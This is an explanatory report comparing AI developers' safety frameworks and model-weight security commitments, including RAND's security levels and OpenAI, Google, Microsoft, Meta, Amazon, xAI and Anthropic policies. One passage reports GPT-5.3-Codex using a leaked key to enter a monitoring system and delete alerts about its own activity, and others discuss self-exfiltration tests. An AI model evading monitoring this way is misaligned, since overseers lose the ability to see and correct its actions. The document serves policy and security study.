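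One reply is that a company can budget for a pause, as Anthropic promised to, or avoid one by doing the security work early. This works for security that takes months to build, but much less well for security that takes years.

Another reply is that a pause gives up less of a company's lead than it appears to if the company's security is so weak that a less careful rival could steal its best model. Continuing to train wouldn't keep that model out of the rival's hands, and the company would be paying for the rival's research.

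But if theft is unlikely, this reply is weaker, and so is much of the case for pausing. The two sides therefore disagree partly about the chance that somebody steals the weights before better security is ready, and partly about who would take over the lead. If an equally careful company took it, the developer would lose money but the world would not be much less safe. But if the new leader left its own weights unprotected, thieves might still be able to steal a similarly capable model.

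## OpenAI's security hardening requirement and its 2025 rewrite (December 2023 to early 2026)

OpenAI published its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own. In it, OpenAI promised to protect the weights of dangerous models and set a rule under which it would stop developing some of them. The rule did not depend on the promise, so poor security alone would not have stopped development. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it linked the two only for the most dangerous models, and it had not yet decided what security to require for those.

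### Scores before and after mitigation

The beta covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without human direction. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each category. For weapons, for instance, a model would be rated high if it gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a threat, and critical if it did the same for people with no training.

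OpenAI planned to determine every rating twice. The pre-mitigation score would come from testing the model without safety measures, including versions that staff had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. The post-mitigation score would come from repeating the tests with safety measures in place. A model that readily explains how to make a weapon, but refuses after safety training, might score high before mitigation and medium after it. OpenAI would test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled, which at recent growth rates happens about every three months.

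The scores fed into three rules:

- If a model scored high or critical before mitigation, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company would harden its security against exfiltration by the time the model reached high.
- OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below after mitigation.
- It would develop a model further only if it scored high or below after mitigation, although work to make the model safer could continue.

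Basing security on the pre-mitigation score made sense, because safety measures do little to restrain someone who steals the model's weights. But OpenAI set no standard for the hardening, which its security team would both carry out and assess. OpenAI suggested measures that the hardening "might require", such as limiting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments.

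### Whether weak security would have stopped development

On a plain reading of the beta, missing the security deadline would not trigger the halt, because OpenAI gave no consequence for missing it and the halt depended on the post-mitigation score.

Suppose a model scores high for biological weapons risk before mitigation and medium after it, and OpenAI keeps the weights on poorly protected servers. OpenAI would be breaking its security promise, but it could still release the model and train it further, because a medium score satisfies the rules for both.

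In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, which has the same structure, staff forecast that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training it until there are mitigations to keep its score at high or below. The company also has to protect the weights against any additional attackers who would now want them, but it does not have to finish that work before resuming training.

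Weak security could raise a model's score in one way, by making it easier for the model to copy its own weights out of the company. A model that could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security" was rated critical for autonomy, which would force a halt. OpenAI sketched one test in which a model tried to break through the defences around its weights, and another in which it tried to persuade employees to copy them. It proposed no similar test of whether human thieves could steal the weights.

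Poor containment would probably not have kept the post-mitigation score high, even though OpenAI counted "containment measures" among its mitigations. OpenAI planned to calculate that score by repeating its tests of the model's abilities, and a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon will refuse regardless of how well its server is guarded.

The deadline is the best argument for reading the beta as implying a pause. If the security work is late, OpenAI can keep its promise only by holding the model below the "high" level until the work is finished. Anthropic had written that consequence into its policy, but OpenAI left it unstated and called a pause in development or deployment a last resort. OpenAI recognised that hardening security takes time, and planned to forecast dangerous abilities so that the work could start early.

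### Version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) replaced the two scores with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI now considered it flawed to repeat capability tests on a model with safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, explained the flaw in a LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). Safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, but users can bypass them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer anyway. A low post-mitigation score therefore gave little information about what a determined attacker could do.

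Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The old limit applied to the risk score after mitigation, so the change was smaller than Fortune's description suggests. Under both versions, OpenAI could release a model with dangerous abilities if it judged the safeguards good enough.

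Version 2 covered three areas:

- In biology and chemistry, a High model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat through connected equipment without human help.
- In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal.
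- In AI self-improvement, a High model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A Critical model fully automates AI research. One sign would be several months in which each new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research and removed persuasion from the framework. It also split up the model autonomy category, and the thresholds no longer mentioned self-exfiltration, which had been the only route by which weak security could have raised a model's rating.

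At the High level, OpenAI required safeguards against misuse before it released a model that was dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, and security controls while the model was still in development. For self-improvement, security controls were the only requirement at this level. OpenAI thus committed to protecting weights before release more clearly than it had in the beta, but it still did not say what would happen if it failed to do so.

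The lack of a security standard would stop development in only one case. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had specified none, so the halt would take effect immediately.

Under this wording, the halt would end once OpenAI had specified the controls, which is easier than putting them in place. A separate rule required enough protection during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI presumably meant to implement the controls before resuming. OpenAI didn't explain whether the halt covered only the Critical model or also others of similar ability, and it had no rule for isolating or deleting existing weights. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and the halt would never happen if that update contained the missing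 standard.

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| When security is due | By the time a model scores high before mitigation | During development of a High model |
| Required security | Left to the security team | A list of practices for High, nothing yet for Critical |
| Condition for release | A score of medium or below after mitigation | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
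| Condition for further development | A score of high or below after mitigation | None stated at High; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards and security controls |
| Stated consequence of failing to secure a High model | None | None |

A security rule that applies during development depends on tests during development. Version 2 dropped the promise to test at every doubling of effective compute. It focused on models that OpenAI planned to deploy, and the company would assess an earlier checkpoint if its forecasts justified doing so. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) described tests during the training of leading models but gave no fixed interval.

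### The security controls for High

In an appendix, OpenAI listed the practices it would require for High models. Staff would identify likely attackers and their routes to the weights, and protect the weights with several layers of defence, including encryption and separate networks. Employees would have access only if their work required it, and would log in from company-managed computers using multi-factor authentication. More than one person would approve changes to critical infrastructure. A team would be on call at all hours, and testers would attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. Outside auditors would check the controls, and OpenAI promised to publish a summary of their findings.

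These measures are sensible, but many are standard practice at large software companies, and OpenAI based them on general standards such as ISO 27001. It wrote that the controls should protect against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from a careless criminal to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard named the groups it was meant to stop. OpenAI could also have specified the adversaries by using RAND's scale of security levels, which was published a year before version 2.

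### The first High models

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. The first model it treated as High was ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published with the launch on 17 July, called the decision a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI made the same decision about gpt-5-thinking that August.

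OpenAI began preparing for High capability in cybersecurity before any of its models had reached that level. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, reported that scores on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI would now plan and test as though each new model could reach High. It judged that GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached High, but expected later models to do so soon.

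OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the first High designation in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests. In one of them, which involved attacking simulated networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model was High, but it was not certain, because the simulated networks had weaker defences than well-protected real ones.

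In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key left in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts about its own activity. OpenAI had not intended this to be possible. After staff fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar methods without success. A company that relies on monitoring to protect its weights has reason to worry about this ability. OpenAI acknowledged that a model with such skills could plausibly copy itself out of the company's systems if it were also inclined to do so and able to work alone for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex met either condition.

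OpenAI published much less about its weight security than about its protections against misuse. For ChatGPT agent, it reported that 16 testers with relevant doctorates submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded its limits for biological risk. AISI also found seven universal jailbreaks, which work on many different dangerous requests, and OpenAI patched them. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported that testers found six complete universal jailbreaks in 3,526 hours of testing one part of its safeguards.

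The ChatGPT agent system card has a short section on weight security, with no test results. It lists access control, hardened infrastructure, monitoring, limits on outgoing data, and teams that respond to intrusions, study attackers and look for disloyal insiders. It also mentions additional controls against theft of a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests.

The security section in the GPT-5.3-Codex card is almost identical. It still describes protecting the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from seven months earlier. Outsiders could not learn from the card what, if anything, had changed in OpenAI's security when its models became dangerous in a second area. OpenAI may well have made improvements in those seven months, and it kept some details of its safeguards in an internal report because they could help attackers.

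In *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI had not clearly stated that it met its own High security standard. He thought the company probably believed it did, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim. OpenAI reported no pause in training over weight security at either designation. Its training pauses later in 2026 had more to do with keeping models inside their test environments.

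### Vague standards

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, was very happy that the beta version of the framework existed, but in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* he found it "very vague" in places and thought its critical thresholds were too high. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, recommended stronger security and a clear list of the safeguards that high-risk models needed.

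Version 2 listed security practices, but Stein-Perlman still called the High standard "super vague". OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but did not say how sure it had to be that they worked. He found the security practices impossible to evaluate because most were general principles. He wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it expected to stop, publish the results of simulated attacks and disclose past security incidents. He also suggested that OpenAI make it very hard for even its own staff to download the weights.

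OpenAI says it withholds details because they could help people get around its safeguards. That is a good reason to keep a network's layout secret, but a weaker one for not naming the kinds of attacker the company expects to stop. Anthropic had been naming the kinds it expects to stop since 2023.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that the wording could matter legally. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of launching the model without safeguards against it acting against its developer's wishes. Version 2 required these safeguards for large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a breach could lead to fines.

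OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also operate alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

Both sides can cite the framework, because its description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy but the requirement doesn't make it a condition. Stein-Perlman had pointed out in April 2025 that it was unclear which abilities triggered these safeguards. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it had only recently noticed the problem, and promised to clarify the text in a future version. It also admitted that its internal monitoring was not yet good enough to meet the requirement if it did apply. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts were again questioning whether the company had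 these safeguards in place.

The security controls for High appear in the same table of requirements, so SB 53 should apply to them too. But a regulator would struggle to prove a breach, because OpenAI never specified how strong the controls had to be.

### Decisions by OpenAI's leadership

Under both versions, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse a decision, and under version 2 its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The Effective Altruism Forum post recommended giving people in safety roles a veto, but OpenAI did not do this.

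Stein-Perlman advised readers to assume that OpenAI would do whatever its leaders wanted. He doubted that the advisory group or the board would object, or would succeed if they did. The board could overrule the chief executive, which partly answers this criticism, and Anthropic's executives made the equivalent decisions under its policy. But Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had written down what would happen to training if its security fell short. An OpenAI executive who learned that the weights of a High model were poorly protected would also have had to decide what to do about training.

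OpenAI also loosened its promise of outside checks. Under the beta, independent experts would audit its capability tests and mitigations. Version 2 called for outside testing of models and safeguards only when OpenAI thought it worthwhile, though it kept independent audits of security controls. Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had ignored the original promise and that the new wording was weaker but more honest.

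### The clause on rivals

Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then adjust its safeguards in that area if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the clause as a response to changes in the industry.

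These conditions are stricter than they first appear, because OpenAI can't relax its rules quietly. But OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has grown, and it can easily remain more protective than a rival that has almost no safeguards.

Stein-Perlman thought the clause was a good addition, though he didn't trust OpenAI to stay ahead of its rivals on safety. He argued that the clause might make the company more willing to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, and that a public admission with some evidence was better than nothing.

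It is unclear whether the clause applies to weight security, because OpenAI's framework counts security controls as safeguards in one part and lists them separately in another. The ambiguity matters because a rival's carelessness about misuse is a poor reason to protect weights less. Thieves would have much less reason to steal OpenAI's weights if a rival published its own, but not if the rival only offered its model online with weak filters.

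## RAND's scale of weight security and the clauses of other developers (from May 2024)

In May 2024 RAND published a scale that lets a developer state which attackers its security should stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and others had promised stronger security for more dangerous models, but RAND thought their policies still lacked concrete security plans.

Google and Microsoft have since used the scale in their own policies. Google, Microsoft and Meta all make further development depend on adequate protection, but their wording could allow them to continue with weaker security. Amazon would hold back only a model's release, and xAI does not specify a level of model ability at which it must improve its security.

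### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, 6 government security specialists and 2 experts on insider threats. It used the interviews and published accounts of attacks to list 38 ways an attacker could get access to a model's weights. Most of these had already worked against real systems. The list also includes a few that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts knew of only from secret cases.

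Four of RAND's nine groups of attacks cover ordinary hacking: running malicious code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The other five cover attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and other ways into closed networks; physical break-ins; tampering with suppliers; and bribing, blackmailing or planting employees. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The list also includes a military takeover of the building.

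The experts then scored each method from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 for each of five classes of attacker, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. RAND put the defence against each method in the lowest security level meant to stop a class of attacker for which that method scored above 1. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company needs defences against them only at the top two levels.

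The scores summarise expert opinion, and the experts disagreed much more about what states can do than about what criminals can do. RAND also warned that it might have underestimated states, because many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scale is therefore least certain at its highest levels, which are the ones the most dangerous models would need.

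### The five levels

Each security level (SL) describes a system that can probably stop one class of attacker. RAND defined the classes by the people, time and money devoted to a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, standard security products |
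| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | States, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
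| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks for training and research |

A company can reach SL1 fairly easily, because large cloud providers supply much of the protection and the company can tighten the rest through settings and policies. SL2 mostly means applying the industry's best practices everywhere, and the main danger is overlooking a weakness. But SL2 does not protect against insiders, which RAND considered one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

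At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker already works there or knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found. It gives fewer people access to the weights and adds a second layer of security in case the first fails. This also helps against outsiders, who often get in by taking over an employee's account or laptop.

The hardware limits at SL4 rely on the weights being too large to copy quickly. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the equipment lets out no more than one megabyte a second. A thief would need about 23 days to copy the model, even using the entire connection. The same rate is enough to send answers to about 5,000 users at once, at 50 tokens a second each. A service with five million simultaneous users would need a thousand times that rate, and a thief who controlled all of it could copy the model in about half an hour. The limit therefore protects a research system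 much better than a popular product.

Even a system that meets its security level will probably fail if enough attackers try. RAND's fourth class includes countries that can run such operations more than 100 times a year. If a system stopped 95% of them, a state that made ten independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The levels also depend on what attackers can do at a given time. Nevo, who led the RAND study, warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If AI lets a criminal group do for $1 million what only a state could do in 2024, a company that still has only its 2024 SL3 measures no longer has SL3 security. In the AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help, which suggests that attacks are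 getting cheaper.

### Why a company can't reach SL5 alone

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic cited this judgment in February 2026 when it dropped its precondition for training.

Defending against attacks at this level is hard partly because a company doesn't know what to expect. The attacker is a state that develops new techniques for a single target, with expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND gives many examples of states using new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. Intelligence agencies know about some of these techniques but keep them secret, so a company can't design defences against them without the government's help.

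A company also can't vet every supplier of chips and equipment to the standard of an intelligence agency, or protect its buildings against an army. To keep doing research, its engineers normally need fast connections and a lot of outside software, and a completely isolated network takes both away.

Many developers were probably a long way from SL5. A speaker in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2.

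### Work on SL5 in 2025 and 2026

The talk set the goal of making SL5 possible for American AI companies within three years. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, is trying to work out how. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security leaders. Nevo proposed a national programme to reach SL5.

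The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains a first set of requirements, adapted for AI data centres from a catalogue of security controls by NIST, the US standards agency. The web version has 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because a company has to plan these years ahead. A developer can add software later, but it can't easily move a data centre or replace all its chips.

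Some of the problems were still unsolved in 2026. It was unclear whether AI chips with the necessary protections would be available in time. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor for part of their protection, and the makers of commercial AI chips did not claim that their hardware could resist an attacker who can physically handle it. The standard might also require staff to carry large amounts of data between sites on physical media, because nobody had shown that fast network connections could be made safe enough. Moving data this way could rule out training one model across several distant data centres.

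RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design for a narrower task, running models that are already trained. The design divides the system into separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Running a trained model involves a few predictable operations, while training involves constant changes by researchers. SL5 may therefore become practical for trained models first, and the checkpoints that a condition on training is supposed to protect would still lack that level of security.

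RAND has also applied its approach to training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal them and defined five matching levels of protection.

### Google's recommended levels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its first safety framework in the same month as RAND's report. Google DeepMind (2025) added a recommended security level for each of its capability thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April of that year, and uses RAND's numbering:

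- For a model that gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, Google recommends "2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.
- For a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, it recommends SL3.
- For a model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost, it recommends SL4.

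None of Google's thresholds calls for SL5. Google reasons that people with few resources would gain the most from a model's help with weapons and are unlikely to be able to steal it. This reasoning, like Anthropic's in 2023, overlooks the possibility that a more capable thief could pass the weights on to them. For cybersecurity, Google accepts that powerful states might want the model. It still thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much to be justified, since defenders could use AI to respond to a theft.

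If a model reaches one of these thresholds, Google must either give the weights the recommended protection or "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate" before releasing the model or developing it further. Google might judge its security adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or because Google thinks publishing the weights would do more good than harm.

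The comparison with other developers could make the recommended level meaningless. Suppose SL3 is recommended for two companies' models, but both companies have only SL2 security. Each could call its security adequate because it matches the other's, and neither would have to improve it or stop training.

Google also adopted RAND's goals without its lists of measures, so outsiders can't check Google's security against a fixed list. RAND described those lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new 2+ level but criticised Google for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

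Google promises a full assessment before a new model's first release outside the company. It may also test earlier checkpoints, but on no fixed schedule, so the condition on further development could first apply after most of the training is over.

### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) rates models low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high needs security that protects against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is close to RAND's definition of SL3. For models rated critical, Microsoft promises its strongest security but says the necessary practices still need work. It expects them to include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

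Microsoft screens its most advanced models during pretraining and afterward, so it should get warning earlier than Google would under its minimum schedule. If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will "pause development and deployment" until it can. On its face, this is the strongest promise about training from any of the five companies.

It is less clear that poor weight security would trigger the pause. Microsoft judges whether its mitigations have worked by re-evaluating the model to check that its capabilities now rate low or medium. These tests, like those in OpenAI's first framework, don't show whether somebody could steal the model. Microsoft could still count theft as a risk it can't mitigate, and it calls security the framework's first priority, which favours that reading.

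Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets demanding conditions for two categories of model, High and Critical. A model is High if releasing it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, such as an attack with biological weapons. It is Critical if continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or if releasing it would uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Meta would release a High model only with enough safeguards, and would continue developing a Critical one only after putting safeguards in place and confirming that they work. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced this version of the framework on 8 April.

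For chemical and biological risks, Meta explicitly counts weight theft as one way a model can be Critical before release. So if a stolen copy could meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, Meta should stop development until the weights are secure. Meta recognises that the necessary restrictions might make normal development impossible, because too many people would need to work with the model.

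Meta promises to prevent theft of Critical models only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its security promise for High models, the less dangerous category, has no such limit. Meta also names no RAND level and doesn't say which attackers it expects to stop, so almost any improvement in access control could satisfy the security clause.

### Amazon, xAI and Chinese developers

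Amazon has one threshold in each of three areas. A model reaches the weapons threshold, for example, if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Amazon then requires safeguards against misuse and measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights. If these don't work well enough, it won't release the model. It has no rule about training, although it tests models during training and would sometimes know that a model was dangerous well before release.

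Amazon describes its existing security in more detail than the other developers do. It encrypts checkpoints, requires hardware keys for access, and uses two-person rules for sensitive operations. It also has long experience running data centres for banks and governments. But it doesn't say what further security a model at the threshold would need.

xAI (2026) takes a different approach in its framework of 30 June. It doesn't tie weight security to any particular ability. Instead it promises to maintain a "Security Goal", a document that identifies the attackers it should stop, including insiders and state-sponsored groups. It bases its security on a NIST standard, SP 800-171, which RAND lists as only one of many SL3 measures. xAI will continue developing a model only if it judges the overall risks acceptable, but it doesn't specify how weak security affects that judgement.

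xAI had been more confident before. In its 2025 framework it called its security standards sufficient to prevent theft of critical model information. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on a blog that tracks AI companies, quoted that claim and concluded that the framework would reduce risk very little. By June 2026 xAI described its standards only as "appropriate".

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. If a company publishes its weights, as the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai have done with some of their best models, a security clause could protect a model only until its release.

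| Developer and version | What triggers the duty | Security required | If security falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | Thresholds for misuse and for automating AI research | 2+, SL3 or SL4, depending on the threshold | No further development or release, unless Google judges its security adequate anyway |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | A high or critical rating | Roughly SL3 for high; the strongest available for critical | Pause in development and release if Microsoft can't mitigate the risk |
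| Meta, April 2026 | A High or Critical rating | Stricter access controls, no named level | Stops release at High and development at Critical |
| Amazon, 2025 | One threshold in each of three areas | Protection against unauthorised access, no named level | Stops release only |
| xAI, June 2026 | None for weight security | NIST SP 800-171 and a separate Security Goal | No specific consequence; development continues only if overall risk is acceptable |

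### Whether one developer's security helps

Google argues that its recommended security levels would have "limited social utility" unless every leading developer applies them. At SL4, it says the whole field must adopt the requirement. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses on careless rivals rest on a similar idea, but of the five companies above, only Google builds the argument into its security levels.

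The strength of the argument depends on how many developers have equally dangerous models. Suppose there are three, and thieves have a 20% chance each year of stealing each one's weights, independently of the others. The chance that they steal at least one model is about 49%. If one developer reduces its risk to 2%, the overall chance falls to 37%, which is a worthwhile improvement. If all three did so, it would fall to 6%. With ten such developers, the same reduction by one developer would lower the overall chance only from 89% to 87%.

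The situation is worse if a determined state targets the weakest developer, because securing one company would then send the thief to another without making a theft less likely. RAND's data on state operations makes this plausible, since a state with a thousand people and several years can study all its possible targets before choosing one.

But Google's argument fails for a developer that is clearly ahead. If only one company has a model that can automate AI research, a thief can't get an equivalent model anywhere else, so whether the thief gets one depends on that company's security. A company also can't usually know during training whether a competitor has privately reached the same point, so it would be unwise to relax its security on the assumption that one has.

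Google also has an interest in this argument, because it excuses weaker security at Google. If each company waits for the others, security across the field stays at the level of the least careful company. A company that improves first at least shows that the security is achievable, and its competitors can no longer use the excuse that nobody else has it.

If the argument is right, it mainly supports common rules. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards and found that an effective system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance and a means of enforcement. California's SB 53 provides some enforcement, but only of the frameworks companies write for themselves.

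The US government has begun work on more uniform standards. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) contains draft security recommendations for NIST. The draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) also included a RAND standard for SL3 and the task force's work on SL5. A published SL3 standard would give auditors specific requirements to check, but NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, so a developer could still choose a lower level or none.

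## Anthropic's second policy says when to isolate weights, delete them or stop training (October 2024)

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced its first policy with version 2.0, which set out what the company would do if it could not protect a dangerous model. It would find a temporary way to secure the weights, such as an isolated network, and delete them if it found none. Until it met the full standard, it would stop training models of similar or greater ability. Version 2.1 of March 2025 specified the thresholds. Version 2.2, two months later, excluded more kinds of insider from the security standard but did not change this procedure.

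The second policy was more exact than version 1.0 about what would happen if Anthropic's security fell short. Anthropic also gave itself more freedom to decide whether a model needed the stronger security.

### The thresholds

In version 1.0, "ASL-3" could mean a kind of model or a set of safeguards. From version 2.0 it meant only safeguards, in two parts: a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft. A threshold could call for one without the other. Anthropic listed four thresholds in version 2.1, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (AI R&D):

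| Threshold | What the model can do | Required security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 (expected) |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 |

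The numbers in the names don't always match the security levels, since AI R&D-4 calls for ASL-3.

Version 2.0 had a single threshold for AI research, which covered both automating a junior researcher's work and dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic then expected a model at this threshold to need protection against states. When it later split the threshold in two, it chose for the lower half ASL-3, which does not protect against a state that specifically targets the company. This lowered the protection Anthropic expected to need, even though a hostile AI programme would have an obvious use for a model that can replace junior researchers.

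A model reaches the AI R&D-5 threshold if Anthropic observes or projects two years of normal progress within one year. Anthropic estimates that effective compute normally grows 35-fold a year, so two years of growth is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) that the pace of research would have to more than double to achieve this in one year. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, better methods would have to contribute the remaining factor of about 290 (35² ÷ 4.2), instead of their usual 8.4. That is about 2.7 times their normal rate of progress on a logarithmic scale.

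ASL-4 security remained undefined, apart from the aim of stopping theft by states. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. But the policy's step-by-step procedure for inadequate security covered only ASL-3. If a model had unexpectedly reached CBRN-4, staff would have had to rely on the policy's general promise alone.

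The policy set no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic listed them among the abilities to investigate, partly because defenders might benefit from the same abilities. The ability to automate sophisticated attacks would therefore not, on its own, have required ASL-3 security.

### How a model came to need ASL-3 security

Anthropic would fully assess a model if its effective compute was at least four times that of the last model fully assessed, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. It aimed to finish each assessment within about a month.

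Staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, even if outsiders improved it with widely accessible techniques. Anthropic wanted a safety margin because someone might steal the model after the tests and make it more capable. For CBRN-3, the company would compare what someone could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed that this person had funding and up to a year, but started with no expertise.

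If staff could not make their case, the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. If they made it only narrowly, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the safeguards were ready. This would have given the company a useful way to slow training early, but the officer did not have to impose the limit.

### What the ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop

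Anthropic would meet the standard when it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed the attackers it had in mind:

- The standard covered politically motivated hackers, criminal hacking groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It also covered state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
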